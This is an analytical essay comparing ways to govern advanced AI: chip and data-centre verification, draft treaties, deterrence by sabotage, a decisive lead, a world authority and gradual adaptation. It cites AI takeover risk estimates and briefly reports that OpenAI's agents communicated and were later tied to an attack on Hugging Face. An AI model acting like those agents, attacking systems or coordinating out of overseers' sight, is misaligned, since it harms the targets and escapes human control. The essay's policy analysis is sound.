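Nobody can yet say reliably which AI systems would be dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes checking whether anyone is using AI chips for large training runs, which is easier to determine. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared existing chips.

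New chips are probably the easiest to track, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms make the specialised memory. In the worst case, governments could halt production at these few factories.

For known data centres, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checking. Three involve equipment:

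- security features inside the chips, which could keep a record of what they had run;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, electricity use, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner has declared.

The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the equipment until engineers solve a long list of problems, such as how to recognise software written to fool the sensors. The RAND working paper has not had formal peer review.

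Weak methods can still deter cheating if there are enough of them. Six independent methods that each had a 5 per cent chance of exposing a violation would together have a 26 per cent chance, just above the 25 per cent in the example. But a government that controlled its engineers closely enough to coach them for interviews could probably silence its whistleblowers too, so some of the methods might fail together.

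Undeclared chips are the weakest point. By the estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten use, there are about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, and researchers have traced the corporate owners of 15.7 million. Much of the rest can probably be traced, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre using more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones.

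The table shows why small sites matter. Its last column gives the time needed to perform 10^24 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in one training run. This assumes that each chip performs a thousand trillion (10^15) useful operations a second.

| H100 chips at the site | What a satellite could see | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size | About 28 hours |
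| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | About 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling | About four months |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | About two years |

A hidden container could thus break the limit within four months. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Satellites can reliably find only sites with at least about 600 times that many chips, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants to find smaller ones. These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that was trying might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

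One illegal training run of 10^24 operations would not be a disaster today, since companies released larger models in 2025. But the danger would grow as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a task that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 in two years, too few for a satellite to find.

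### Draft treaties and their critics

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to restrict research as well as chips because computing needs are falling. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 operations, monitor training runs above 10^22, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models. The training limit would be severe, because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft allows.

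Frontier AI research is harder to inspect than a building, but probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check what these people are working on. It does not specify which research to ban, and agreeing on that may be harder than agreeing on the inspections.

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They concede that it would give up useful technology and the United States' lead, and could expose secrets to inspectors. Critics can add that a government able to track chips and question researchers could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reason to worry about the present course, but it doesn't show that the monitoring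 would stay within its limits.

The lack of political will is a more immediate obstacle. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledged the problem and proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing has not gone much further than that.

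In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a milder plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the timetable reported in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China would stop developing new models in 2029 and bring most other countries into a consortium by 2030. AI could then become as capable as the best human experts, but no more capable until researchers could verify that a system was honest and well-meaning.

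This plan keeps far more of AI's benefits, and in the group's scenario AI and robots do most of the work in the economy by 2035. But a country that broke the agreement would already have AI that could do expert research, so it might get dangerously far ahead before anyone could respond. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop earlier, which would give inspectors more time, though governments would have less reason to sign.

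Both plans assume that governments can still act when they decide to. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who used to head safety at the American government's main AI agency, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more later. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That number is a personal judgement, but his advice on timing does not depend on it. Waiting lets more chips spread and methods improve, and both make inspection harder.

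### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments that cannot agree might still deter each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that if one state tried to dominate through AI, others would sabotage the attempt. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on that state's training runs and, if those failed, strike its data centres. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

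The threat of sabotage acts on the first step by making it less worthwhile to race alone. If sabotage reduces a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 0 with probability *m*, the expected payoff from racing is 4(1 − *m*), which is less than the 3 from pausing once *m* is above 25 per cent. Sabotage thus serves the same purpose as a treaty's penalty but doesn't require a treaty. For the threat to work, a government has to notice its rival's project in time and be able to do damage that is slow to repair. The rival also has to believe the threat and know roughly what would provoke sabotage.

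Detection is even harder than under an agreement because there are no inspectors. The threat of sabotage also gives each side a reason to scatter, bury and guard its data centres. Rendall and colleagues cite several critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argue that mutual sabotage of AI probably would not work. Leaders may also be unwilling to attack a nuclear-armed rival. If they became frightened enough to make the threat credible, they would be more likely to start a war by mistake.

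Supporters of deterrence by sabotage can point to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges in about 2010 without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it rebuilt its programme. Deterrence might also require many attacks over many years. If each attack carried an independent 2 per cent risk of war, twenty attacks would carry a combined risk of about 33 per cent.

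An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects instead that nuclear-style deterrence breaks down when the first mover gains a huge advantage. Two governments could then enter a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that its rival will get it first. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that sabotage is supposed to happen before either side finishes. That answer works if the last stage of development takes years, but not if it takes weeks and nobody outside the project can see it.

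### Getting far enough ahead to slow down

Some people, including Aschenbrenner, would rather win the race than stop it. They propose that a country or coalition use part of its lead to work on safety, which it could do for a time without falling behind.

Pausing to make superintelligence safe requires a long enough lead over competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think even five years might not be enough time for the safety work.

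A leader that speeds up to lengthen its lead can end up shortening it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead at the present pace and starts working 50 per cent faster. If its rival speeds up by the same amount in response, the rival can cover the gap in four months. The leader is just as far ahead technically but has two months less for safety work, and tests that take a fixed amount of time become harder to fit in.

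Advocates of this strategy can reply that AI will speed up safety work too, so a short lead may be enough. Some AI companies hope to automate much of their alignment research. Scher and colleagues think the first systems capable of helping might not be able to solve the hardest problems, and that developers could not be confident such systems were trustworthy. More capable systems would be more useful, but also more dangerous if they were untrustworthy. The plan could work, but a government would be relying on it when a mistake would do the most harm.

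A coalition has a better chance than the United States alone, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control essential parts of the chip supply. But it would also give spies more places to steal models from. China could reasonably see the coalition as an attempt to dominate it, whatever the members said about safety. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's warning about AI seriously but argues that nobody should use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

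Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. The United States would give up some of the advantage of being first, but it would preserve the possibility of an agreement, which a public attempt to gain a decisive lead might rule out.

### A world authority

Bostrom's singleton, a single world authority, would end the competition because it would have no rivals. To deal with lone attackers, Bostrom also considered preventive policing, in which the authorities watch people closely enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. Together, the two would interrupt the first and third steps, but the authority could still lose control of its own AI systems.

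Bostrom imagined an extreme version of such policing in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He offered this as a thought experiment and was aware of how governments might abuse it.

The obvious danger of a singleton is tyranny. People have usually escaped bad governments through revolt, defeat in war or flight, and an authority that covered the world and watched everyone could prevent all three. If it had a 1 per cent chance each year of falling permanently into the hands of a tyrant, the chance of this happening within a century would be 63 per cent. A singleton would therefore need to be extremely stable in both its power and its good behaviour.

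Defenders can reply that a singleton need not be a world government, because Bostrom's definition also covers an effective system of rules with a narrow purpose. A treaty that reliably stopped every country from building superintelligence would be a limited singleton, even if governments remained independent in everything else. This makes the idea less alarming, but it also brings back the problems of inspection and political will.

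Governments considered a limited authority of this kind after the Second World War. In 1946, American officials proposed that an international agency take over dangerous nuclear work. The Baruch Plan, based on this proposal, went to the United Nations that June, but members never adopted it. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought the American negotiator doomed the plan by adding conventional sanctions, although the Soviet Union would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The United States could not get the Soviet Union to accept common control even though it was the only country with atomic bombs at the time.

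### Many small adaptations

Garreau and Lanier doubted that any single plan would decide the outcome. In their Prevail scenario, people respond to new technologies through many local changes, such as new customs, laws, professions and ways of cooperating. These changes could interrupt any of the four steps, but usually only after trouble has begun. They don't require anyone to predict the course of a technology, which is an advantage if Dertouzos was right to argue in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that reason alone was an inadequate guide to the future.

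Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence for this view. When they appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they infected. Programmers developed something like an immune system, and he estimated that the damage from viruses was less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses seldom kill anyone by saying that people would respond far more vigorously to a deadly threat.

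His example shows that defences can emerge without a central plan, but average damage is the wrong measure for a threat that has to succeed only once. A more vigorous response might also come too late. On 11 September 2001, passengers on United Flight 93 learned by telephone that hijackers had flown other aircraft into buildings. They adapted in less than an hour and fought back without instructions from above, but they knew to do this only because three other aircraft had already crashed.

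Better evidence would come from measuring how long people take to respond to new dangers, and whether that time is shrinking as fast as the technology is advancing. In 2026, about ten weeks passed between the first message among OpenAI's agents and the day the company connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. The case for Prevail would be stronger if companies recognised the next few problems of this kind in days, and then in hours. It would be stronger still if they caught dangers that had never caused an incident, because Prevail otherwise depends on the first disaster being small.

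### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Step it mainly interrupts | What has to be true | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Spread and loss of control | Everyone capable of the research gives it up | Those who ignore the ban may gain |
| Differential development | Spread | People can identify protective technologies early, and defences arrive first | Much AI research is both protective and dangerous |
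| Verified agreement | Rivals cannot stop alone | The expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating | Small hidden sites and secret research |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals cannot stop alone | Governments see a project in time and can do lasting damage | Sabotage may lead to war |
| Decisive lead | Safety traded for speed | The lead is long, secure and spent on safety | Seeking it makes rivals hurry |
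| Singleton with preventive policing | Rivals cannot stop alone, and spread | The authority stays accountable | A tyranny that nobody could end |
| Unplanned adaptation | Any, once trouble appears | People survive the first failures and learn quickly | One failure may be too many |

Governments could pursue narrow relinquishment and faster work on defences alongside a treaty or before one. Inspection and sabotage are harder to combine, because a saboteur could use the inspectors' register of every chip's location to choose targets. A country might refuse to declare its data centres for that reason alone, so rivals who want inspections would probably have to stop threatening each other's sites first.
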